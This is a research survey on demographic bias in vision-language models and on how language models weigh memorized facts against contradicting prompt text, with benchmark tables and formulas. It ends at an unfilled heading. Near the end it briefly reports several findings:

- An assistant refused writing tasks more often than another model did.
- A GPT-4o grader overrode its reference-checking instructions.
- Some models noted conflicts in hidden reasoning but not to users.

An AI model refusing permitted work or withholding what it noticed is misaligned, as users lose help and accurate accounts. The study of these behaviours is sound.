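### Does a larger dataset make it worse?

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared three ViT-L/14 models, trained one each on OpenAI's data, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The test used portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same gray T-shirt and had a neutral expression, in front of a white background. The models classified each portrait as either "human being" or one of the seven non-human and crime-related labels from OpenAI's test.

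| Training data | "Human being", all faces | "Criminal", Black women | "Criminal", Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

The table shows how often each label came first. The mean probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 in the model trained on LAION-400M to 0.65 in the one trained on LAION-2B, and for Black women from 0.22 to 0.45. ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 73.9% to 75.4%, so someone choosing a model by that test would have preferred the one trained on LAION-2B.

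The closed list makes these numbers look worse than they might in other uses. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", and the list did not include "man", "woman" or "face", which partly explains the low rates in the first column.

The underlying change in similarity may also have been small. For a single face, the increase in cosine similarity that would raise the probability of "criminal" from 0.22 to 0.65 is

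$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.22/0.78}\approx 0.019,$$

if the similarities of the other seven labels stay the same. The published probabilities are averages over many faces, so this is only a rough guide. Even a shift that small would matter to anyone who used the model with such a list.

Clothing, lighting and expression are the same in all the studio portraits, so they can't explain differences between groups. But an unsmiling face against a plain background resembles a police mug shot, which may raise the score for "criminal". If mug shots on the web show Black men disproportionately often, the format could affect their scores most. Holiday snapshots might give different results.

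The comparison between LAION datasets uses only two models, which differ in more than the size of their data. LAION-2B includes image-text pairs with CLIP scores too low for LAION-400M, and its model processed about 32 billion training examples, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M model. Some of the difference in results might also come from the random seed.

Birhane and colleagues also ran a hate-speech detector on samples of the captions. It flagged 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B. This difference is statistically clear but small, and the flagged captions may not be about crime or Black people, so the increase doesn't explain the change in the models.

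The team's later study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), covered 14 models. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced that models trained on larger datasets were more likely to classify Black and Latino people as criminals. This rise occurred in the larger ViT-L models, but in the smaller ViT-B models, the probability of classifying Black and Latino men as criminals fell as the dataset grew. More data therefore can't be relied on to remove this error.

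Scale also affects models' biases in judging people's character from their faces. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that the larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of these biases resembled that of human biases.

### Neckties, hair and other things beside people

The gender of the person in a photo can also affect how well a model recognizes objects. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP and two models that build on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. They used 25,215 photos from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. Each photo had a label for a man or a woman, such as "groom" or "mother",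 and the test covered 408 kinds of object.

For each object, the researchers calculated average precision separately for photos with men and photos with women. This score is high when a model ranks photos that contain the object above those that don't. All three models had large gaps between the two scores for many objects. For example, they did better at finding neckties when the person in the photo was a man.

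The usual summary score hides these gaps because it averages over all objects. If $C$ is the set of objects and $\mathrm{AP}_c$ is the average precision for object $c$, the difference between the two summary scores is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\mathrm{AP}_c^{\text{men}}-\mathrm{AP}_c^{\text{women}}\right).$$

Averaging gender gaps across objects can hide bias because positive and negative gaps cancel. Suppose a model scores 70% on neckties with men and 50% with women, but 50% on handbags with men and 70% with women. It averages 60% for both genders, even though each object has a 20-point gap. Averaging the absolute gaps would avoid the cancellation.

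Hall and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, another collection of everyday photos, to check whether the gaps were specific to one dataset. CLIP had gaps of more than 5 points in the same direction in both collections for 20 objects, and Detic did for 15.

Some of these gaps may come from the photos and their labels. The researchers found that the meaning of "necktie" and the prominence of hair differed between pictures of men and women. Average precision also depends on how common an object is, since even a random ranking scores higher when more photos contain it. Men wear more neckties, which could raise the score for photos of men even if the model recognizes ties equally well in photos of men and women.

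Another experiment used word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from text alone. Many objects that word2vec associated with one gender were also easier for the image models to recognize beside people of that gender. The text side of CLIP may therefore contribute to the problem, although news articles and photographs could independently reflect the same habits of dress.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

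For years, researchers could only assume that such biases came from the training data, because nobody had labelled the people in it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label them. They ran a program that draws a box around each person on the 376 million images they could download. After discarding boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, they had about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

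Three vision-language assistants then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes by gender. The researchers used 100,000 of these, mostly ones that all three had labelled the same way, to train and test a classifier, which they then ran on every box. The classifier's possible labels were "male", "female", "mixed" for a box with several people, and "unclear".

They built the race and ethnicity classifier in a similar way, but first searched for captions with words related to each of seven groups, such as country names. They kept an image for training only if all three assistants also assigned it to the same group.

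About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times the share that showed Black people, the next largest group. In more than half the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity was unclear.

The researchers next looked for images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

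| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high in these images as in LAION-400M as a whole. Negative captions were also more common for men than for women (33% against 21%, excluding neutral captions), and most common for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

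The crime figures only partly match OpenAI's 2021 tests, though Girrbach and colleagues present them as confirmation. Both studies found a stronger link with crime for men than for women. However, in the OpenAI tests, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues found that CLIP gave crime-related labels to white faces more often than to Black or Middle Eastern ones. OpenAI's training data is private, so it isn't possible to tell whether this difference comes from the data or from the list of labels.

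To find other themes, the researchers had an assistant describe each person, then extracted topics from the descriptions. They measured the link between a group $i$ and a topic $t$ by pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)P(t)},$$

which is zero if they occur together only as often as chance would predict. The most closely linked topics included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women. This measure picks out distinctive topics, which need not be common. Sepak takraw, a ball game played in Southeast Asia, was among the top topics for both Southeast Asian men and women, but few of their photos can show it.

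### What automatic labels leave out

The labels are based on how people look to a classifier, not on how they identify, and they have no category for people who are neither men nor women. Race and ethnicity labels have no firm right answer, and even human observers often disagree on them. When two people checked 648 images, their agreement with each other was 0.654 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average agreement with the classifier was nearly as high, at 0.638.

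The labels can also create some of the patterns they are meant to measure. Girrbach and colleagues found that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was barely visible. If it labels anyone in a suit as a man, the data will overstate the link between suits and men. The race classifier learned from captions that mentioned particular countries and cultures, so the links between its labels and regional topics come partly from how the researchers built it.

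### How much simple co-occurrence explains

With the labels in place, the researchers could compare the dataset's gender imbalances with those of models trained on it. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women. The share that showed only women was the dataset's bias for the word. For the model, they calculated

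$$d(c)=\frac{\overline{\cos}(F,c)-\overline{\cos}(M,c)}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\overline{\cos}(F,c)$ is the average cosine similarity between word $c$ and a set of images of women, $\overline{\cos}(M,c)$ is the same for men, and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation over all these images. A positive value means that the model associates the word more with women.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the dataset's. The line explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on the set of test images, and the highest figure was for images from LAION itself. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it explained 64% and 63%. The paper's summary of "60–70%" is a reasonable rounding for this list of words. The fit was worse for a second list, which contained more adjectives and other general terms.

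The 60–70% figure measures how well the dataset predicts which words lean towards men or women, and how strongly they lean relative to one another. It doesn't measure how much of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. If a model exactly doubled every imbalance in its data, a linear fit would explain 100% of the variation, even though half of the bias would come from the model amplifying the data.

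The rest of the variation may have several sources. For example, a word that rarely appears beside a person can still pick up associations from other words it often appears with. Fitting a curve instead of a line improved the prediction by only one to three points. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about race because too few captions with the relevant words came with images of people who were not white.

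### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Hospitals could use zero-shot classification to screen X-rays for many diseases without collecting labelled examples of each. CheXzero, for example, compares an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Its developers started with OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further on X-rays and radiologists' reports on them.

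Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested how often the model missed illness in different groups. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, the model detected three conditions about as accurately as the radiologists or more accurately. But its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did.

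On a much larger collection from a Boston hospital, the model was more likely to miss illness in women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. Its rate of wrongly reporting no finding differed by around 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. In a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48 kinds of finding examined, and the gap between the youngest adults and people over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of them.

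The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. This suggests that the model was biased towards labelling these patients healthy, not just less accurate at reading their X-rays. If young patients in the training data were usually healthier, using signs of youth as a cue would improve the model's accuracy on average but make it more likely to miss illness in young patients.

The model's internal vectors contain information about age and race. A linear probe of these vectors ranked patients aged 18 to 40 above others 94% of the time, and Black patients above others 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Radiologists who tried to identify race from the same X-rays did only slightly better than chance. The probe results do not show that the model uses this information for diagnosis.

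It is also unclear whether web pretraining is the cause. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already found that ordinary X-ray classifiers missed illness more often in under-served groups. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with such a classifier. CheXzero had smaller gaps on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, while the ordinary classifier generally had smaller gaps elsewhere. The hospital data could therefore have caused much of the problem.

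Adding the patient's details to the text, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for lung opacity and for X-rays with no finding, but not for pneumonia.

General-purpose assistants can also give different diagnoses when only the patient's stated race or sex changes. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 diagnostic cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. The study found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt and none with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, although smaller differences could have gone undetected.

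### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy would be to train on balanced data, but developers would have to balance the images for each word separately. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women could still associate nursing with women if 90% of the pictures of nurses showed women.

Balancing a dataset by gender can waste a lot of data. If 90 of 100 images of nurses show women and 10 show men, discarding images until the numbers are equal leaves only 20. Repeating the images of men avoids the loss but adds no variety. Balancing for race and age as well would divide the images into even smaller groups, and the automatic labels are least certain for race.

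Balancing each word would also leave the indirect associations between words in place. Girrbach and colleagues recommend studying racial bias with rebalanced data, but note that measuring how training choices affect inherited bias requires training CLIP from scratch.

### Correcting descriptions and attention heads

A cheaper approach is to change the class descriptions. One method finds a direction in CLIP's text vectors that represents gender and removes it from the description of each occupation. If $g$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the simplest version replaces a description's vector $w$ with

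$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g.$$

The new vector has no component along $g$, so differences between images in that direction no longer affect the score. This leaves the image encoder unchanged, but gender may also affect the image vectors in other directions.

Yeo and colleagues compared a method of this type with their own, which corrects individual attention heads in the image encoder. On images where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, they compared how much each head favored the right or wrong class when the model erred and when it answered correctly. Heads with more influence on the errors probably encoded the cue, and those with more influence on the correct answers probably encoded the class.

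The method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It replaces the output of each cue-carrying head with that head's average over the dataset, then strengthens the class-carrying heads in directions that match GPT-4o's text descriptions of how the classes differ.

The researchers tested this on computer-generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations, using 25 to find the heads and the other 152 for the test. The table shows the average gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

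| Encoder and occupations | No correction | Corrected descriptions | Corrected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ten most biased | 74.0 | 36.2 | 10.0 |
| ViT-B/16, all | 16.3 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14, ten most biased | 54.7 | 29.7 | 18.0 |
| ViT-L/14, all | 12.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| ViT-H/14, ten most biased | 67.7 | 32.5 | 27.4 |
| ViT-H/14, all | 15.2 | 9.4 | 10.1 |

The drop from 74.0 to 10.0 is large, but the researchers picked the ten occupations because the uncorrected model had its largest gaps there, so almost any change would probably have narrowed some of them. Across all occupations, both methods removed roughly a quarter to two fifths of the gap, and correcting the descriptions worked slightly better for the two larger encoders. A gap can also narrow because accuracy falls for the gender that did better, so these figures alone don't show that the model became more accurate.

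Correcting attention heads may also remove information that other tasks need. In bird photos, Yeo and colleagues found separate heads for the background and for the association between background and bird, so they could weaken the association and mostly keep the model's knowledge of the background. For gender, the same heads carried both the knowledge of gender and the association, so a model corrected this way might be worse at finding photos of women when a user asks for them.

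The method's success with backgrounds also varied. With ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 74.6%, but it raised accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photos only from 66.1% to 66.3%. It also needs some examples with known classes and cues, though the model's predictions of gender were 99% accurate and worked as well as human labels.

### Gender bias in assistants

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) asked 22 open assistants whether people in photographs had certain personality traits, skills or jobs. The researchers removed photos that revealed a person's occupation, and the assistants could always answer "unsure". Every assistant's probability of answering "yes" differed significantly between men and women on more than 65% of the personality traits. The assistants tended to associate negative traits, such as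 "moody" and "arrogant", with men.

Fine-tuning gave the best balance between reducing bias and keeping other abilities. Training all the language model's weights reduced bias more than training a small set of added weights, but also hurt performance on general tests more.

However, the training target rewarded the assistants for giving "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, which leaves nothing for "unsure". That treats men and women equally, but "unsure" is the only sensible answer to whether a stranger in a photo is arrogant. The researchers chose this target because the assistants rarely gave "unsure" a high probability to begin with.

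An assistant's bias can also depend on the examples in its prompt. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six assistants up to eight images with sample answers before each new image. They measured bias as the error rate on images of men minus the error rate on images of women.

In one test, models were given an image of a person at work and had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored −27.5 points, meaning that it made more errors on women than on men. After eight examples that showed only women, it scored +27.2. Examples of one gender generally left accuracy for that gender about the same and increased errors on the other.

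The shift was mostly in the same direction regardless of an assistant's initial bias. The effect was smaller when the assistants wrote captions and disappeared when they answered questions about a picture's content. The researchers suggest that examples affect gender bias only when the answer contains gendered words.

Zero-shot bias also varied by task. Phi-3.5-vision's error rate on the pronoun test was 13.0 points higher for men than for women, but there was almost no gap in its captions for COCO photos. The caption test counts a caption with no gendered words as correct, so a model can avoid errors by writing "person".

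Choosing examples that resembled the new image did not help, because the collection they came from had about twice as many men as women and the chosen examples reflected that imbalance. Standard measures of caption quality hardly changed as the bias shifted, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem. Replacing the example photos with computer-generated ones, while keeping their captions, reduced the bias in most of the assistants without making the captions worse.

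## Language models that recall a fact instead of reading it

A statement in a prompt can change which facts a language model gives, just as the examples in a prompt can shift an assistant's gender bias. In the earlier example, "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", the memorized answer is "Warsaw" and the in-context answer is "London". Researchers can repeat this test with thousands of facts. The conflict is also easy to see, whereas in an altered riddle it may depend on a single changed word.

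### Measuring which answer wins

For a prompt $x$, the probabilities of the memorized and the in-context answer are

$$P_{\text{mem}}=p(\text{Warsaw}\mid x),\qquad P_{\text{ctx}}=p(\text{London}\mid x).$$

They need not add up to one, because the model can also name a third city. In practice, researchers often let the model write a short answer to each of many prompts, then count how often the memorized answer appears ($n_{\text{mem}}$) and how often the in-context one does ($n_{\text{ctx}}$). Some studies combine the two counts in the memorization ratio,

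$$M_R=\frac{n_{\text{mem}}}{n_{\text{mem}}+n_{\text{ctx}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the memorized answer to 10 of 100 questions, the in-context answer to 30 and something else to 60. Its memorization ratio is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, even though it gave the memorized answer to only 10% of the questions.

### From swapped names to coherent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced names in passages so that the text conflicted with what a model had learned in training. They changed one passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, then asked the model whom the United States had fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

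The researchers tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, that they had trained further to answer questions using a passage. On questions that had appeared in that training, or new questions whose answers had, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Much of this memory came from the question-answering training rather than pretraining. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% for those whose answers had not. Adding passages with swapped names to the training set cut the first figure to 1.9% and the second to zero. It also raised accuracy on unaltered passages with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

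The Poland example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers tested GPT-2 and Pythia models without further training, so the memorized answers could come only from pretraining. Because Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public, they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

The more often a country appeared, the more likely the models were to give its real capital. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital with a common name, such as Beijing, than one with a rare name, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. As model size increased, models gave more memorized answers, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

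Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that crude word swaps made false evidence too easy to reject. One altered sentence called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting each wrong answer instead. Models readily gave the wrong answer when this passage was their only evidence. When they also received a passage supporting the memorized answer, they tended to give the memorized one.

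### A replication with 31 models

In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They paired 218 countries with false capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and used smaller sets of prompts to test five other kinds of fact. The table gives the average share of memorized answers and its rank correlation with model size. The correlation would be +1 if larger models always gave more memorized answers than smaller ones, and 0 if size and memorization were unrelated.

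| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorized answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| All six | | 24% | +0.53 |

The overall trend confirms the earlier result, but it doesn't hold within every family. Averaged over all countries, Pythia gave the memorized capital in about 64% of cases at 2.8 billion weights, 34% at 6.9 billion and 44% at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues had tested Pythia only up to 2.8 billion, where memorization was highest. Among the Qwen3 models that had been post-trained (trained further to become assistants), the correlation for capitals was only +0.14.

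### Facts the model never knew

A model that answers "London" may have learned the correct answer, Warsaw, but followed the prompt anyway, or it may never have learned it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low memorization ratio can't distinguish these cases. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also asked for each fact without a false statement in the prompt. As described earlier, the smaller models recalled no book authors, so their low memorization on that topic shows that they hadn't learned the facts.

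Recall without a conflict rose steadily with size, from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, so some of the correlation between size and memorized answers must come from larger models knowing more. This would explain why the correlation in the table is weakest for capitals and official languages, which even fairly small models knew, and much stronger for authors and founders, which those models mostly didn't know. The figures for capitals and languages are therefore better evidence of how size affects the choice between two available answers.

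Another way to handle the problem is to test only facts the model already knows. Xie and colleagues went further and showed each model a passage it had written to support its own answer. If the model then changed its answer, they discarded the question, because the memory was evidently not firm. On one set of questions, Llama2-70B changed its answer in 2.3% of cases and Vicuna-33B in 16.6%.

### Where frequency stops mattering

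Fouilhé and colleagues could not count names in the newer models' private training data, so they estimated each country's frequency from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news. They then sorted the prompts into ten equal groups. Memorization clearly rose with frequency in 17 of the 31 models. The table shows some models that followed this pattern and some that did not.

| Model | Memorized, rarest tenth | Memorized, most common tenth | Correlation with frequency |
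|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8% | 54.7% | +0.64 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | +0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | +0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | +0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct-14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

The flat results mean different things. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorized capital, so any effect of frequency would be hard to see. Ministral-3 Instruct-14B gave the memorized answer in about 80% or more of cases for every group except the rarest, which left little room for the rate to rise. Qwen3-Base-14B is the clearest exception, because it gave the memorized answer in 21% to 32% of cases in every group, and that rate could have risen or fallen.

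Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or the general word counts may not match Qwen3's training data. The second explanation fits poorly with Qwen3-Base-4B, which shows a strong frequency effect by the same word counts and was reportedly trained on the same amount of text, 36 trillion tokens. It seems more likely that larger models store rare facts firmly, but the experiment does not test this directly.

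Frequency may also matter more when the prompt has already drawn out the memorized answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studies such cases, including ones where a model commits to its own answer before it receives the conflicting text. In five models, each one-unit increase in the log of a fact's popularity cut the odds of following the text by 31% to 40%. A Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time for the facts it had learned least firmly and 53.8% of the time for those it had learned most firmly.

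### Post-training and phrasing

Averaged over the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered memorization by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3. It raised memorization by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, which started from the same pretrained models as the Reasoning versions. The effect also varied widely by model size and topic. On book authors, post-training lowered memorization by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3 Instruct-8B.

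These figures may not apply to everyday use. To compare the models fairly, Fouilhé and colleagues gave each one the same plain text, without the formatting that assistants normally receive, and read only the first ten tokens of each answer. Reasoning models therefore had no chance to reason at length.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. With a plain question-and-answer layout, Qwen3-14B never favored the memorized capital. It did so in 71.0% of cases when the prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", and in 95.0% when the ending was "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest difference between wordings as 80 points, but the detailed results show 95.0. The older GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points.

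Testing a single layout therefore can't show how strongly a model relies on memory. The effect of layout also weakens the evidence that frequency doesn't matter for Qwen3-14B, because the test of frequency used the layout in which the model nearly always copied the false capital.

Other changes to the prompt also had large effects. Stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of in-context answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. A coherent passage supporting the false fact raised the share in all 31 models, as expected from Xie and colleagues' results. But placing 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised it from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, so relevance can't be the only reason longer passages have this effect. The same text lowered the share by 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model.

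Some models appear to copy the city regardless of what the sentence says about it. The smallest Pythia model ranked "London" above "Warsaw" in 96% of cases with the original statement and in 97% when the prompt stated that the capital is *not* London. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 51% to 9% with the negation. An answer that matches the context therefore does not prove that a model has read the context correctly.

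### Attention heads that favor one answer

To find out where in the network the choice appears, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes the model's internal state after each layer and converts it into word probabilities as though it were the final layer. At layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta_\ell=\log p_\ell(\text{London})-\log p_\ell(\text{Warsaw}),$$

which is positive when the state favors the in-context answer. In all the model families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. That agrees with the earlier finding by Meng and colleagues that middle layers recall a fact before later ones pass it to the output.

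Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. Each head adds a vector to the model's internal state, so they could calculate how much that vector raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". They called a head a memory head if it consistently favored the memorized answer, and an in-context head if it consistently favored the one in the prompt.

They then multiplied the internal values of one memory head in Pythia-1.4B by −0.7, which reversed its contribution. In-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. The difference between common and rare countries also disappeared. Strengthening the head raised memorized answers only to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise reports that copying from the context is easier to induce than recall.

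The head seems to supply knowledge about places rather than act as a general switch between memory and context. The words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical, and when the researchers applied the same change to a broader set of facts, both memorized and in-context answers became less common.

### Why the heads change roles

Li, Chen and Tong found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) that an attention head's role can reverse even within one topic. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, they chose four heads that strongly affected answers to prompts with a single false sentence about a capital. Switching off any of them made the model more likely to give the answer in the prompt. When a coherent passage replaced the sentence, switching off two of the four made the model less likely to give that answer.

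Combining changes that worked separately also had limited success. With a coherent passage, the probability of the memorized answer was 0.03. Changing the best head raised it to 0.12, and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each change alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

A simplified network with two layers shows how one head can do both jobs. Li and colleagues considered training it to recall facts and to copy whatever word had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the Poland prompt, the head in the second layer can attend to "Poland" and output the stored capital, or attend to "London" and copy it. The model gives the memorized answer when

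$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4.$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to "London" and "Poland". $C_3$ is the strength of copying, and $C_4$ the strength of the stored link from Poland to Warsaw. If $C_3=C_4=1$, $C_1=2$ and $C_2=3$, the two sides are about 7.4 and 20.1, so the answer is "Warsaw". Raising $C_1$ to 4 increases the left side to about 54.6, and the answer becomes "London". More training on a fact could strengthen $C_2$ and $C_4$, which would explain the effect of frequency.

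Copying also depends on the head in the first layer, which marks each word with the one before it. If a researcher removes that head, the head in the second layer can no longer find the word to copy and recalls the fact instead. A researcher who removed both heads because both had supported copying would also remove the memorized answer.

The JuICE method avoids this by running the model twice. It uses just four examples to choose attention heads that have either the desired effect or no effect on each type of conflict. The first run records the outputs of these heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them to the model's internal state. On Gemma-2B, average accuracy on six kinds of fact rose from 11.3% to 75.3% when the context was a single false sentence, and from 0.2% to 73.4% when it was a coherent passage. JuICE can also make the model rely more on the context, but a person has to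 choose whether to increase or reduce that reliance.

Earlier work found simple internal controls that can steer a language model between using its context and using its memory. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that steering a model through one of its parts does not prove that the model normally makes its choice there. It proposes testing these controls by swapping internal values between prompts that attribute the same claim to high-authority and low-authority sources.

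### Which answer is right?

The short Poland prompt leaves unclear whether the user wants the answer given in the text or the true answer. A model should use genuine updates in the text but not planted falsehoods, so how often it answers from the text does not measure its quality.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified answers that each model gave consistently. They then used the same conflicts between these answers and a passage in tasks with different explicit instructions. In some tasks they told the model to rely only on the passage, in others to rely only on its own knowledge, and in others to report both views.

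OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on the passage when it should have used its own knowledge, and sometimes did the reverse. When it had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that disagreed and 71.8% with an implausible one that disagreed. When it had to use the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its knowledge than with passages that agreed. Conflicts had little effect when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

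The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one documented answer, so GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction but did not necessarily accept a falsehood. Making it rely more on context would help it answer from the text but harm its ability to answer from its own knowledge. Adding an explanation of the conflict to the passages had this effect on the models in the study. Repeating the passage also helped them answer from the text, and did less harm when they had to use their own knowledge.

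A conflict can also affect a model that grades other models' answers. In one case, a model correctly reported that a passage recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o was supposed to check the answer against a reference, but marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

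How a user states a claim can be a legitimate reason to believe it more or less. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, from "London might be the capital" to an appeal to an official source. To control for a general preference for "yes" or "no", they asked about both the true and the false answer, and counted a model as following the claim only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They also left out facts that the model could not recall.

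Across 16 models, formal language and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while expressions of doubt and reports of someone else's belief were less so. These differences are reasonable. The models were also more likely to accept a claim that began with "Suppose", which makes sense if the user wants to explore a hypothetical case. Claims phrased as if to a small child were among the most persuasive of all, which is harder to defend because baby talk provides no evidence.

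Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often, while the Qwen3 assistants changed little with size. Instruction tuning usually made models rely less on these claims, but Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 points more often after tuning. This fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that post-training made Qwen3 models recall less.

An assistant can also point out the conflict and let the user decide. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models do this. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then generated realistic documents that supported a wrong answer. On these multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer. Across these and two older sets of conflicts, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

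In a second test, users asked the models to write something based on the document, such as a blog post or an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Nearly all responses flagged the least plausible claims, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

A model may detect a conflict without telling the user. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave with their answer. Many chat services hide the reasoning by default, so the user would see only the document's claim repeated as fact.

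## Language models that answer the familiar version of a puzzle

Language models have memorized many famous riddles and puzzles along with their answers. If someone changes a detail that changes the answer, a model may still answer the original version. This resembles what happens when a prompt contradicts a single memorized fact, but it is harder to spot because most of the prompt matches the memorized text.

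### The surgeon who is plainly the father

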